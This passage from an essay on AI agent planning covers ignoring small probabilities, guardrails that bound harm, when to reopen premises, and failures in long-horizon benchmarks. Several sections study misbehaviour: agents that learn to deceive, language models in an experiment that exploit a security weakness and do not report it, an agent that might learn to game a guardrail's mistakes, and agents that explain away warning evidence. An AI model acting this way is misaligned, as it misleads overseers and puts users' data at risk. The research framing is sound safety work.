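| One premise throughout | 1 | 0.1% |
| One premise throughout and 100 more at single steps | 101 | 9.6% |

The horizon alone therefore doesn't determine the total risk. Someone who wants to estimate it has to count the premises that can fail separately.

### Why philosophers ignore small probabilities

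The migration agent ignores small risks to save effort. Philosophers who defend ignoring small risks usually want to stop tiny probabilities from dominating a decision. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) discusses a case called Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks for a little money and promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. If you give the promise even a tiny credence, and there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, the stranger can raise the offer until paying has the higher expected utility.

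The St. Petersburg game raises the same problem with a fair coin. Someone tosses the coin until it lands heads, and pays you $2^n if this takes n tosses. The expected payout is infinite, because every possible number of tosses adds $1 to it, but half the time you win only $2. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who introduced the game, suggested treating very small probabilities as zero.

Kosonen reports several proposals for how small a probability must be before it can be ignored. The Comte de Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, because that was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk that reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 on similar grounds. The philosopher Bradley Monton recently chose about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is between the chances of a fair coin landing tails 50 and 51 times in a row.

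Buffon's example also shows how ignored risks add up. If the daily risk stayed the same, the man would have a 3.6 percent chance of dying within a year and a 31 percent chance of dying within ten. He can reasonably ignore the chance of dying today, but he should still make a will at some point. A million risks below Monton's threshold add up to less than about one in 2 billion. But an agent that ignored only risks that small would save almost no work, because it is rarely that sure of anything.

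The philosopher N. J. J. Smith defended ignoring small probabilities in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014). *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, an essay from the research organization Rethink Priorities, explains his reasoning with a building plan that calls for a board 10.5 centimetres wide but allows an error of 2 millimetres, because a closer fit would not make the building better. Smith thinks that every rule for a practical activity needs such a tolerance, including the rules of decision theory. He concludes that for any gamble, there is some probability below which an agent can ignore outcomes and still decide rationally.

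Rethink Priorities worries that this assumes what Smith needs to prove, namely that ignoring these outcomes doesn't make a decision worse. Tolerances are also risky in a long plan because small errors can add up. One board that is 2 millimetres too wide will do, but a hundred of them side by side are 20 centimetres too wide. Smith doesn't propose one threshold for all decisions, and Kosonen notes that when a decision has finitely many possible outcomes, the threshold could be lower than any of their probabilities. In that case, the migration agent could not ignore any outcome.

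Monton goes further than Smith and argues that people should ignore very small probabilities, partly because they live only once. Rethink Priorities illustrates this with a choice between a guaranteed 990 and a gamble with a 0.001 chance of winning 1 million and a 0.999 chance of losing 10. The gamble has a slightly higher expected value, 990.01, but someone who can take it only once will almost certainly lose. This argument weakens as a plan gets longer. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance of winning at least once is 63 percent. If each database deletion has a 0.001 chance of causing a disaster, an agent that deletes 1,000 databases has the same 63 percent chance of causing at least one.

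### Kosonen's objections and the revised rules

In its simplest form, the rule tells an agent to drop every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1, and maximize expected utility. The result depends on how finely the agent divides the outcomes. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a drive to the grocery store with a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident. The chance of an accident in any one inch of the drive is far smaller, so a driver who considers one inch at a time can ignore the risk in every inch and leave the seat belt off.

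In some lotteries, every outcome is improbable and none seems safe to ignore. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) points out that anyone who ignores small probabilities needs a way to recognize these lotteries, and argues that the available ways lead to a dilemma. Kosonen considers treating outcomes as the same if the agent values them equally. Equally bad accidents would then count together, wherever on the road they happened.

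Even then, the simple rule values a free ticket with a tiny chance of winning $1 million no more than having no ticket. Using the ignored outcomes to break ties fixes this case but not more complicated ones. Kosonen finds *tail discounting* more plausible, in which the agent ranks a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and cuts off probability equal to the threshold at each end.

Suppose the migration agent uses tail discounting with a threshold of 0.001. If it treats the 1,000 separate databases as one gamble, it ignores the chance of losing six or more but counts the much larger chance of losing between one and five, so it no longer overlooks the accumulated risk. But if it applies the same rule to the single database with 1,000 tables, it ignores the whole 500-hour loss, because the probability of that loss is only 0.001.

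Tail discounting can also lead an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Suppose its threshold is 0.01 and an event has a probability of 0.02. If the event doesn't happen, the agent wins $1. If the event happens, the agent faces an even chance of winning $1 or losing $1 million, but it can swap this gamble for a certain $0.

Beforehand, the agent prefers not to swap, because swapping would lower its chance of winning $1 from 0.99 to 0.98 and the agent ignores the 0.01 chance of losing $1 million. If the event happens, however, the chance of that loss rises to 0.5, and the agent will swap. The agent foresees this, so it will pay a small fee now to remove the option of swapping, even though it could keep the original gamble for free by not swapping later. Kosonen considers letting the agent commit to its original plan instead. If the event happened, the agent would then have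 to accept an even chance of losing $1 million in order to win $1, which no reasonable view recommends.

A related view, closer to planning from settled premises, is that people should take everything they know as given and then maximize expected utility. Kosonen imagines that you hold a lottery ticket that wins a modest prize if you guess at least five of seven numbers. Another ticket wins a great prize if you guess all seven, but you know that you won't, so you think it is worthless. If you learn that you have guessed five, you no longer know that you won't get all seven, and you will exchange the first ticket for the second. Before you learn this, you regard that exchange as a mistake, so you will pay to prevent it. This problem arises whenever later evidence could unsettle a premise and the agent can't rule out such evidence in advance.

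### Ignoring what the evidence can't measure

Rethink Priorities defends ignoring small probabilities only when they reflect ignorance about how the world works, not when the agent knows them precisely, as with the chance of 100 tails in a row from a fair coin. Weather forecasters may be able to tell a 0.1 chance of rain from a 0.3 chance, but not 0.11 from 0.12. Likewise, nobody has evidence that could show whether the stranger's promise has a probability of 1 in a billion or 1 in 2 billion, although the decision to pay may depend on which it is. If an agent's evidence isn't precise enough to tell a probability from zero, the agent may treat it as zero. This makes the threshold less arbitrary, because it depends on how precise the evidence is.

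This defence works less well for a long plan. Suppose the agent can't tell whether each database has a probability of 0, 0.0001 or 0.001 of being live. The difference is small for one deletion, but over 1,000 deletions the chance of losing at least one live database is 0, 9.5 percent or 63 percent. If the agent rounds each risk down to zero, it treats the whole plan as safe even though its evidence doesn't rule out a 63 percent chance of a loss.

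A Rethink Priorities essay describes a similar problem, in which an asteroid is heading for Earth and a missile has a probability of somewhere between 0 and 1 in 900 million of deflecting it. Treating this probability as zero seems reckless. The essay's best answer is that an agent may act on any credence its evidence allows, and should choose a high one if underestimating the probability would be worse than overestimating it. Rounding down to zero is easier to defend when improbable events could make an action either better or worse. For example, a terrorist might steal the missile and use it to steer the asteroid toward Earth.

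Deleting a live database also does far more harm than checking a test copy, because the deletion is permanent and the check wastes only a minute. By Rethink Priorities' own reasoning, the agent should plan as if each risk were 0.001.

### An act, a plan or a lifetime?

Yoaav Isaacs argued that ignoring small probabilities causes trouble when an agent makes a series of choices. According to Kosonen, Smith and Monton both replied that an agent should judge relevantly similar choices together, and should not ignore a risk if its total across those choices is above the threshold. The agent must then decide which choices to group together.

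If the migration agent applies its threshold of 0.001 to each deletion, it ignores every risk and has a 63 percent chance of losing at least one live database. If it applies the threshold to the whole plan, it has to consider all 1,000 risks, because together they far exceed 0.001. It could ignore them all only if each were about one in a million or less. A later section describes how planners divide a fixed total risk among their steps. But a limit on each plan is easy to avoid, even by accident. If the company submits 1,000 jobs with one database each, every job stays within the limit, and the chance of losing at least one live database is again 63 percent.

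Applying the threshold to the agent's lifetime prevents this, but then the agent could treat almost nothing as settled. An agent that will take a million actions could ignore only risks of about one in a billion each. The company could also avoid a lifetime limit by giving each database to a new agent.

Kosonen describes a similar problem for groups of people. In one example, an asteroid is almost certain to hit Earth, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it at a small sacrifice to their operators. If every operator ignores that tiny chance, nobody tries, even though together they would probably succeed. Each operator could consider the group's combined chance instead, but it is unclear who belongs to the group or what small risks the others face. If the group is large enough, its members may never be able to ignore anything. Considering the combined chance also makes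 no difference when everybody relies on the same premise. A million people who pay the mugger are no more likely to be rewarded than one, because every reward depends on whether the mugger has magical powers.

An agent that multiplies each risk by its loss doesn't need to decide whether to assess risks one at a time or across the whole plan. If deleting a live database would lose 500 hours of work, a 0.001 risk of deleting it has an expected loss of half an hour. A reliable one-minute check is therefore worth making for each database, whether the plan involves one or a million. If a mistake would lose only ten minutes, the check wouldn't be worthwhile for any number of databases. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao defends this kind of calculation by arguing that, over a larger series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to choose the option with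 the highest expected value every time.

A threshold can still save work, but its designer should group together all the actions that risk permanently losing the same thing, whichever job or agent they belong to. The designer also needs to know roughly how bad that loss would be. The agent can't multiply probability by severity for a disaster nobody has thought of, because it has no estimate of either.

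### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) design an idealized agent to avoid disasters that nobody has described to it. The agent has a credence in each of many *world-models*, which are complete hypotheses about what it will observe and how much reward it will receive after any series of actions. It updates these credences by conditionalization. At each step, it selects world-models from most to least probable until their total credence exceeds a fixed threshold β. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

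Suppose four models have credences of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and β is 0.95. The agent considers the first three, whose credences add up to 0.98, and ignores the last. So it also uses a threshold, but to choose which models of the world to consider, not which risks to count at each step.

An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor, such as a human or a program known to be safe. At each step, the agent picks a world-model and a model of the mentor at random, in proportion to its credences, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn. If that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the worst-case value of every plan is zero.

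Cohen and Hutter prove that if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. Suppose nobody has yet wiped a server. One of the agent's world-models makes the same predictions as the true one until somebody wipes a server, and then predicts zero reward forever. Nothing the agent has observed so far counts against this model. While the agent considers it, wiping a server has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or leaves the choice to the mentor.

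If the agent's initial credence in the doomsday model is w, the probability that it never causes the event first is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w

If w is 0.001, a β of 0.95 guarantees nothing, because the formula gives a negative number, but a β of 0.99999 guarantees a probability of at least 0.99.

This formula doesn't include the number of steps, so the guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime. Ignoring a world-model is like relying on one premise throughout a plan. The proof shows that the agent's credence in the true model has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its initial value. Until the event happens, the agent's credence in the doomsday model stays in a fixed ratio to its credence in the true model. The risk that the agent drops the doomsday model therefore doesn't build up step by step.

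The theorem assumes that the agent initially gives some credence to the true world-model and its doomsday variants. It also assumes that a program can detect the event from the agent's history and latest action, within set limits on time and memory. "Wiping a server" meets this condition, but "wiping a server that secretly holds live data" may not. The guarantee covers only the first occurrence of an event. Once the mentor has deleted one database, the theorem doesn't rule out the agent deleting 999 more, each with a small risk that nothing in its history reveals.

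In the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. Cohen and Hutter could not prove how long this takes. Computing the agent's credences is intractable in general, so it can be run only with very simple sets of models.

### Bengio and colleagues' limit on harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a guardrail that checks each action an agent proposes and rejects it if the risk of harm is too high. They compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its estimates of the risk, low estimates from the others can outweigh the correct member's warning. If it uses the highest estimate instead, it won't underestimate the risk, but a single alarmist could block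 every action.

The guardrail therefore ignores implausible theories. It ranks the theories by credence and keeps each one whose credence is at least a fraction α of the combined credence of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Then it uses the highest probability of harm under any remaining theory.

Suppose four theories about a deletion have credences of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and give probabilities of harm of 0.001, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. The average probability of harm, weighted by credence, is about 0.066. With α at 0.05, the guardrail drops only the last theory and estimates the risk at 0.5. With α at 0.1, it also drops the third, because 0.09 is less than a tenth of 0.99, the combined credence of the first three theories. Its estimate then falls to 0.05, which is below the average.

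Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the initial credence in the true theory, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the guardrail never underestimates the risk of any action at any step. This holds even if earlier actions influence later data. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the guardrail can use a simpler rule. It multiplies each theory's credence by the probability of harm under that theory, then uses the harm estimate from the theory with the highest product. After enough data, that estimate is at least as high as the true risk, but the theorem doesn't include a bound on how much data is needed.

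They tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a single reward is too large. The program began with equal credence in 1,024 possible descriptions of the rewards. A 95 percent guarantee would require α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The researchers ran 10,000 games with each guardrail, and each game lasted at most 25 actions.

With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected nearly every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it allowed most actions and explosions were common. It usually underestimated the danger of actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5. Averaging the theories prevented all explosions when the limit on acceptable risk was low, but not when it was higher.

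Explosions were also common with a guardrail that used the true probability of harm and allowed any action with a risk of up to 0.1. Bengio and colleagues calculate that 25 actions with a risk of 0.1 each lead to an explosion with a probability of 1 − 0.9^25, or about 0.93. The risks accumulated because the guardrail limited only the risk of each action.

A designer can limit the total risk by allowing much less risk per action. If the guardrail has at most a probability δ of ever underestimating a risk, and it allows a risk of up to C per action, then the chance of any harm in n actions is at most δ + n × C. To keep this at 2 percent over 1,000 deletions, the designer could set δ to 0.01 and C to 0.00001, but a guardrail that strict may reject almost every action.

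The guarantee also requires some initial credence in the true theory, and a designer who doesn't know how much can't tell whether α is low enough. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to define harm and how to search for cautious theories quickly. They expect to estimate the credences with neural networks, which make mistakes, and an agent trained to get its actions approved might learn to exploit those mistakes.

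## When should a settled premise be reopened?

During a long plan, an agent may discover that a premise it settled at the start is false. Suppose the migration agent settles at noon that the database is a test copy, and plans to start migrating at 11 p.m. without a backup and wipe the old server at midnight. At 3 p.m. it opens a table and finds an order dated that morning. Whether it can change its mind depends partly on how it stored the premise.

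### Why evidence can't lower a probability of 1

Bayes' rule shows why conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1. Let c be the agent's credence in a premise p, and let e be some new evidence. After learning e, the agent's credence in p should be

c × P(e | p) / [c × P(e | p) + (1 − c) × P(e | not p)]

where P(e | p) is the probability of finding the evidence if the premise is true. If c is exactly 1, the second term in the brackets is zero. The top and bottom of the fraction are then equal, so the new credence is 1, however much better "not p" explains the evidence. If the premise rules the evidence out altogether, the fraction becomes 0/0 and the rule gives no answer.

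Evidence can still lower a credence that is slightly below 1. An order dated this morning is 18 times as likely in a live database as in a test copy, so each independent sign of this strength divides the odds on a test copy by 18. An agent that starts with a credence of 0.98 that the database is a test copy drops to 0.73 after one such sign and to 0.13 after two. An agent that starts at 0.999999 needs five signs to drop to 0.35, and one that starts at 1 would still be at 1 after a thousand. A program can reach 1 by accident, because ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds 1 − 10^−17 to exactly 1.

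The remedy is *provisional reliance*. The agent stores its credence of 0.98 that the database is a test copy and, separately, a mark that this premise is settled. While the mark is there, the agent plans as if the premise were true, but new evidence still changes the stored credence. When the order lowers that credence to 0.73, the agent removes the mark and accounts for the uncertainty again.

This uses up some of the effort that settling the premise was supposed to save, since the agent has to keep updating a credence it doesn't use in planning. An easier version leaves the credence at 0.98 and updates it only when a warning sign from a short list appears. Neither version helps an agent that explains the evidence away, as Claude models did in the 2026 security incidents covered in a later section.

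### Beliefs that leave out the truth

An agent without a credence of 1 can be just as hard to correct if the truth is not among the possibilities it considers. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) models an agent that repeatedly chooses between honesty and deception. Honesty earns 10 points. Deception earns 100 points if it succeeds and loses 100 if the agent is caught. Compared with honesty, deception therefore gains 90 points or loses 110, so by the break-even formula it has the higher expected score only if the risk of getting caught is below 0.45. The agent doesn't know this risk and can believe only values within a fixed range.

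The theorem covers cases in which the true risk is above the break-even point, so that honesty is the better choice. If the range of risks the agent can believe in lies entirely below that point, it will end up deceiving every time. Suppose the true risk is 0.8 but the agent can't believe in a risk above 0.1. After 100 attempts, it has been caught about 80 times, but its estimate still can't exceed 0.1. At that estimate, it expects deception to earn 80 points per attempt on average, when deception actually loses 60. A premise stored with probability 1 is the extreme case, in which the range contains a single value.

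If the whole range lies above the break-even point, the agent always ends up honest. If the range includes values on both sides of that point, the agent can't keep deceiving constantly, because it would learn that the risk is too high. It can stay honest, but it then collects no evidence about the risk, so it could still hold an optimistic belief and try deception again.

The false premise can also concern how two quantities are related. Xu and colleagues describe an agent that can either agree with users who hold mistaken beliefs or correct them. The agent assumes that the chance a user approves of being agreed with and the chance a user approves of being corrected add up to 1. Suppose users really approve of 60 percent of agreements and 80 percent of corrections. An agent that always agrees sees 60 percent approval, infers that corrections would get only 40 percent, and so never tries one.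 Everything it observes fits the premise, because it could only discover the mistake by correcting users.

To test the theorem, the researchers had six language models play a version of the deception game in which they could exploit a security weakness or report it. Each run lasted 50 rounds, and the prompt included the last ten outcomes. The true risk of getting caught ranged from 0 to 1. Models told to be optimistic about the risk kept exploiting the weakness almost every time, even when they were nearly certain to get caught. Models told to be pessimistic almost never exploited it, even when there was no risk. A third group was told to estimate the risk from experience but keep the estimate between 0.1 and 0.6. These models exploited the weakness less often as the risk rose, but many still did so sometimes when the risk was above 0.45.

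The optimistic instructions also told the models that they rarely updated their belief about the risk, "even after failures", so the researchers had asked for much of the stubbornness they observed. The experiment shows that a premise in an agent's instructions can outweigh a visible record of failures, but it can't show that models get stuck this way without such instructions. In the third group, the short history may have contributed, since ten honest rounds in a row would remove every earlier failure from the prompt.

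Xu and colleagues recommend designing agents that can't form optimistic beliefs about such risks. This works for deception, which the designer wants to prevent even when it would succeed. It works less well for the database migration, because the agent could never become confident enough to skip the backup, even after the owner had confirmed that the database was a test copy.

### Bold and cautious agents

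An agent that can change its mind still has to decide when reconsidering is worth the time. In Michael Bratman's 1987 theory of planning, an intention settles a question about what to do. Someone who decides to fly to Boston on Friday stops comparing days, looks for a hotel near the airport and turns down invitations for Friday evening. The decision would be little use if they reopened it every hour, so intentions resist reconsideration. People mostly follow habits about when to think again, and Bratman judges those habits by how well they work in general, much as Ross and Schroeder judge procedures for forming beliefs.

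Computer scientists turned this theory into a software design, the *belief-desire-intention agent*. Rao and Georgeff (1995) explain that the three parts represent the agent's information, motivation and deliberation. The agent repeatedly observes the world, updates its beliefs and decides whether to reconsider its intentions. If it does reconsider them, it deliberates and makes a new plan where necessary. Then it takes the next action. FF-Replan instead makes a new plan whenever an outcome differs from the one it planned for.

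*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) summarizes two degrees of commitment that Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque distinguished in 1990. A *fanatically* committed agent keeps a goal until it believes it has achieved the goal or never can. An agent with a *relativized* commitment may also drop the goal when it believes a condition specified in advance has been met. For example, the migration agent could commit to migrating tonight unless it finds recent orders.

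Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested how often planning agents should reconsider their plans. They used Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and an agent scores points by reaching them before they vanish. A *bold* agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, and a *cautious* agent reconsidered after every step. The researchers varied how fast the world changed and measured the share of available points each agent won. Bold agents did better in slowly changing worlds, where cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better in rapidly changing worlds because they noticed sooner when their target had vanished or a closer one had appeared.

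Later experiments by Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), show roughly how fast the world must change before the cautious agent outperforms the bold one. They used a grid 20 squares wide and ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps. The rate of change, meaning the number of steps the world took for each action by the agent, ranged from 1 to 80. When planning took no time, the bold agent won more points up to a rate of about 28, and the cautious agent won more above that. Holes lasted between 240 and 960 of the world's steps, so at a rate of 28 the agent had about 9 to 34 actions before its target disappeared. When making a plan took four time steps, the cautious agent suffered most, because it spent that time before every move.

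The worst thing a bold agent can do in Tileworld is walk to a hole that has disappeared. The migration agent can do far more damage, so it shouldn't rely only on the rate of change to decide when to reopen its premises. It can be bold while it copies tables, because it can copy them again, but it should reopen its premises just before it wipes the old server.

### When it pays to think again

Schut and Wooldridge wanted an agent to choose for itself how bold to be. They started from work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treated thinking as one more action the agent could take. The value of thinking is the expected improvement in what the agent does next, minus the expected loss from the delay. The agent should think again when this value is positive, and otherwise carry on.

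In Tileworld, they replaced this calculation with a simple estimate. The agent continues toward its target if

distance to the target < average distance to a square / expected number of new holes

and reconsiders otherwise. Suppose the average square is 9 steps away and the agent expects that three holes have appeared since it last deliberated. The right-hand side is then 3, so the agent carries on if its target is two steps away and reconsiders if it is five steps away.

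When planning took no time, this adaptive agent did better than both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change. When planning took longer, it won about as many points as the bold agent with far fewer actions. It became less committed to its plans as the world changed faster and as planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain the effect of longer planning by the greater number of changes that can happen while the agent is planning.

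The researchers told the agent how often holes appeared, which few real agents would know. The agent could also see its whole world, and its actions always worked. A migration agent would need a rough estimate of how often a database that looks like a test copy turns out to be live, and of how often somebody starts using a test copy for real work.

In general, an agent should reopen a settled premise when the expected value of the information it would gain by rethinking the premise outweighs the time and effort required, as with any other check. An agent that treats the premise as certain will expect to gain nothing from rethinking it, which is another reason to store the original credence.

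### Withdrawing what depended on a premise

Once the agent gives up a premise, it also has to give up the conclusions that depend on it. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Jon Doyle developed *truth maintenance systems*, programs that record a justification for each conclusion, listing the premises and other conclusions it rests on. If the agent retracts a premise, the system withdraws every conclusion that has lost its support. Here are five things the migration agent accepts at noon, and what happens to them after it finds the order.

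| | What the agent accepts | What it rests on | After the agent retracts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The database is a test copy | Assumed | Withdrawn |
| 2 | The new server has enough disk space | Assumed | Kept |
| 3 | The job needs no backup | 1 | Withdrawn |
| 4 | The migration will take one hour | 2 and 3 | Withdrawn |
| 5 | The agent can wipe the old server at midnight | 4 | Withdrawn |

Without these records, the agent might remember to add a backup but forget to change the time for wiping the server. With a backup, the job takes three hours and ends at 2 a.m., but the agent would still wipe the server at midnight, deleting a live database it hadn't finished moving.

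A conclusion can have more than one justification. If the agent also knows that the company backs up every database each evening, items 3, 4 and 5 remain justified even if item 1 is withdrawn, because item 3 has a second justification. A justification can also depend on the absence of a belief. The agent could assume that the database is a test copy as long as it has no sign of recent orders, and the system would then withdraw item 1 as soon as the agent recorded such a sign.

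An agent can also use the records to trace any belief back to the assumptions behind it, as Doyle (1977) explains in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*. Suppose the agent finds at midnight that the migration hasn't finished, which contradicts item 4. That item rests on 2 and 3, and 3 rests on 1, so if the agent reasoned correctly, at least one of assumptions 1 and 2 is false. It can ignore everything else it has assumed about the company's servers. Doyle called this *dependency-directed backtracking* and reported that it was much faster than traditional methods, which undo decisions regardless of what caused the problem. The agent can't tell from the records which of the two assumptions is false, but if it has kept its credences, it can start with the less certain one.

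Doyle later pointed out that a truth maintenance system only makes sure that beliefs fit the recorded justifications, and doesn't keep them consistent in any important sense. The agent could accept both "it is a test copy" and "it contains this morning's orders" if nobody had recorded that one counts against the other. The system also can't undo actions, so if the agent finds the order after wiping the server, withdrawing item 5 won't bring the data back.

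Revising a large plan takes work. *Rational Distributed Reason Maintenance for Planning and Replanning of Large-Scale Activities* (Doyle and Wellman, 1990) proposes revising a part of a plan only if the expected benefit of finding and changing it exceeds that of leaving it alone.

*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) shows that how much an agent has to revise depends on the plan's structure. The paper calculates how many actions an agent has to recheck when one action, chosen at random, can no longer go ahead. In a serial plan, where each of n actions depends on the one before, a failure at the first action affects all n and a failure at the last affects only one, so the average is (n + 1)/2. If the actions don't depend on one another, the agent always has only one to recheck.

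For a plan with 20 actions, that means rechecking 10.5 actions on average if the plan is serial, 3 if it consists of four separate chains of five, and 1 if all the actions are independent. These are worst cases, because an action may still work if the agent finds a substitute for the one that failed. The averages come from counting alone, so they don't depend on the rest of Tewari's model, whose costs were not measured in real agents. They give designers a reason to split a long plan into separate chains where possible, particularly if its early premises are uncertain.

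### How beliefs and intentions depend on each other

In the five-item example, a change in belief changes the plan. Van Zee and colleagues develop a logic for this connection. They separate *strong* beliefs, which don't depend on the agent's intentions, from *weak* beliefs, which do. Their robot Bobby intends to buy food, so it weakly believes that it will be able to cook this afternoon. If it learns that it has no money, it must drop the intention to buy food. It must then also drop the belief that it can cook and any other plans that relied on that belief.

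In this logic, an agent that intends an action must weakly believe that the action will have its effects. It doesn't have to believe that the action's *preconditions* (the things that must be true for the agent to carry it out) hold, as long as it doesn't believe that they fail. Bobby can plan a dinner without knowing whether your friends are coming, and has to drop the plan only when it finds out that they aren't. New intentions can't change strong beliefs, so Bobby can't conclude that it has enough money just because its plan depends on having it.

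This makes it easy to start planning, but it sets a very low standard for keeping a premise. If an agent believes whatever has a credence of at least 0.95, it believes that a precondition fails only when its credence in the precondition is 0.05 or less. Until then, the logic allows it to continue. An agent that has found this morning's order still has a credence of 0.73 that the database is a test copy, so it may keep its plan to migrate without a backup. By the break-even formula, it should have abandoned that plan at any credence below 0.996. An agent can use logical consistency to work out which intentions to drop after it rejects a premise, but it needs to know the stakes to decide when to stop relying on one.

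### Listing the warning signs in advance

Human planners face the same problem over much longer periods. In the early 1990s, the American research organization RAND developed a method for US Army planners, who were trying to look up to 30 years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out five steps, which apply equally well to the migration agent's premise that no forgotten program still writes to the old tables.

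1. Identify the important assumptions, which are those whose failure would significantly change the plan. This one qualifies, because if it is false, wiping the old server will destroy new data.
2. Ask which of them a plausible event could overturn during the period the plan covers. A program that runs only at the end of the month could overturn this one.
3. Choose *signposts*, events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption is becoming weaker. A new row in the old tables after the switch would be one.
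4. Look for *shaping actions*, which influence whether the assumption holds. The agent could switch off write access to the old tables.
5. Look for *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure. The agent could keep the old server for another two months.

Signposts make reconsideration easy and routine. Because the agent already knows what to look for, it doesn't have to re-examine a premise at every step or wait until the plan goes wrong. But a signpost is useful only if the agent would see it in time, so a new row that appears at the end of the month doesn't help if the agent wiped the server on the tenth.

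The method can't protect a premise that nobody lists. In *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), Dewar gives the example of someone who plans a romantic dinner at a seafood restaurant without wondering whether the guest eats seafood. Organizations also forget assumptions they once stated openly, because people stop questioning them once they become part of standard procedures. Dewar suggests showing the list to people who didn't make the plan, since they may notice what the planners took for granted. Ross and Schroeder argue that agents must settle some premises by default, which implies that an agent's own list will have similar gaps.

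Evidence that the method works is thin. Dewar and colleagues concede that no one can prove a planning method's worth in the short term, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. Dewar adds that surprises that never happened are hard to count. In late 2000, he and his colleagues told a manufacturing company that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had fully done so. Dewar concluded that the warning had left the company partly prepared and less than completely surprised.

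## Do language-model agents settle premises too early?

The planners in the earlier sections settle premises by a rule that people can inspect, such as a credence threshold or a list of assumptions. A *language-model agent*, a language model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task, usually has no such rule. It runs in a loop that sets no credence threshold. The model writes text, which may include a command, then a surrounding program runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

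Researchers therefore have to infer what an agent has settled from what it writes, what it checks and how it acts. An agent can write "this looks like a test copy" and still ask the owner, or write that it isn't sure and then migrate immediately. Its actions are better evidence than its words, so if it skips the backup when it could easily have asked the owner, it is probably planning as if the premise were true.

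By the standard of the earlier sections, an agent settles a premise too early if it skips a check that would have been worth the effort, even if the premise turns out to be true. Most studies of language-model agents record whether the agent completed its task, but few record how much effort a check would have taken or what the agent stood to lose.

### What goes wrong in long tasks

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark for finding where agents fail as tasks get longer. It covers websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. The researchers lengthened tasks by inserting steps that no agent could skip or by joining several tasks into one. For websites and operating systems, they started from tasks that GPT-5-mini always completed, so that later failures would come from the added length. They tested GPT-5-mini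 and Claude Sonnet 4, both well behind the best models of late 2026. The agents succeeded in 1,137 of 3,132 runs, or 36 percent.

With the robot arms, the GPT-5 agent's success rate fell unevenly as tasks got longer, from 93 percent at the first level to 41, 26 and then 7 percent. If each second-level task had simply combined two independent first-level tasks, the agent would have completed about 86 percent of them.

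Another language model then read the 1,995 failed runs and chose a cause for each from a list of seven. The researchers checked these labels using 40 failed runs. Two human experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judging model agreed with a human at 0.84.

One of the seven causes is the *false assumption*, in which an agent relies on something it has learned to expect without checking whether it is true in the current task. For example, an agent writing database queries assumed that every table had a column called "created_at". Another assumed that certain files belonged to the user without looking up who owned them. A third opened a report on product reviews in an online shop, saw "126 records found" and gave 126 as the number of reviews.

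False assumptions caused a small share of the failures. On websites, they accounted for 1.4 percent of GPT-5-mini's failures and 5.4 percent of Claude's, and in databases for 7.5 percent of GPT-5-mini's. Planning errors, such as skipping a step or doing steps out of order, were the most common cause for both models, at 65 percent for GPT-5-mini and 47 percent for Claude. Running out of memory for earlier information caused 18 percent of GPT-5-mini's failures and 2 percent of Claude's. Claude more often failed to notice or cope with changes in its surroundings.

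Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. They say memory failures are rare in short tasks, while false assumptions and planning errors occur in both short and long tasks. But they break the causes down by domain and by model, not by task length, so their figures don't show the shift directly. Some of the totals also conflict. Memory limits, forgetting and false assumptions together account for 20.8 percent of one model's failures and 6.6 percent of the other's, but they report an overall share of 27.5 percent, higher than either.

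The small share for false assumptions probably understates how often these agents settled premises too early, because the other categories include similar mistakes. One agent's command failed for lack of permission, and the agent carried on as if it had worked. Wang and colleagues count this as a problem with the environment. Another agent saved a list of files to disk, saw nothing on the screen and reported that there were no files. The command had sent its output to the file, so the agent should have expected an empty screen. In both cases, one more command would have exposed the mistake.

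Some premises go unchecked, though, because the agent has no way to check them. In one example, a robot arm grasps a cube without confirming its color. The robot agents could only move an arm, open or close a gripper, or return to the starting position. They also had to write the whole plan before the first movement, so they had to assume the cube was the right one.

### When the unchecked premise is dangerous

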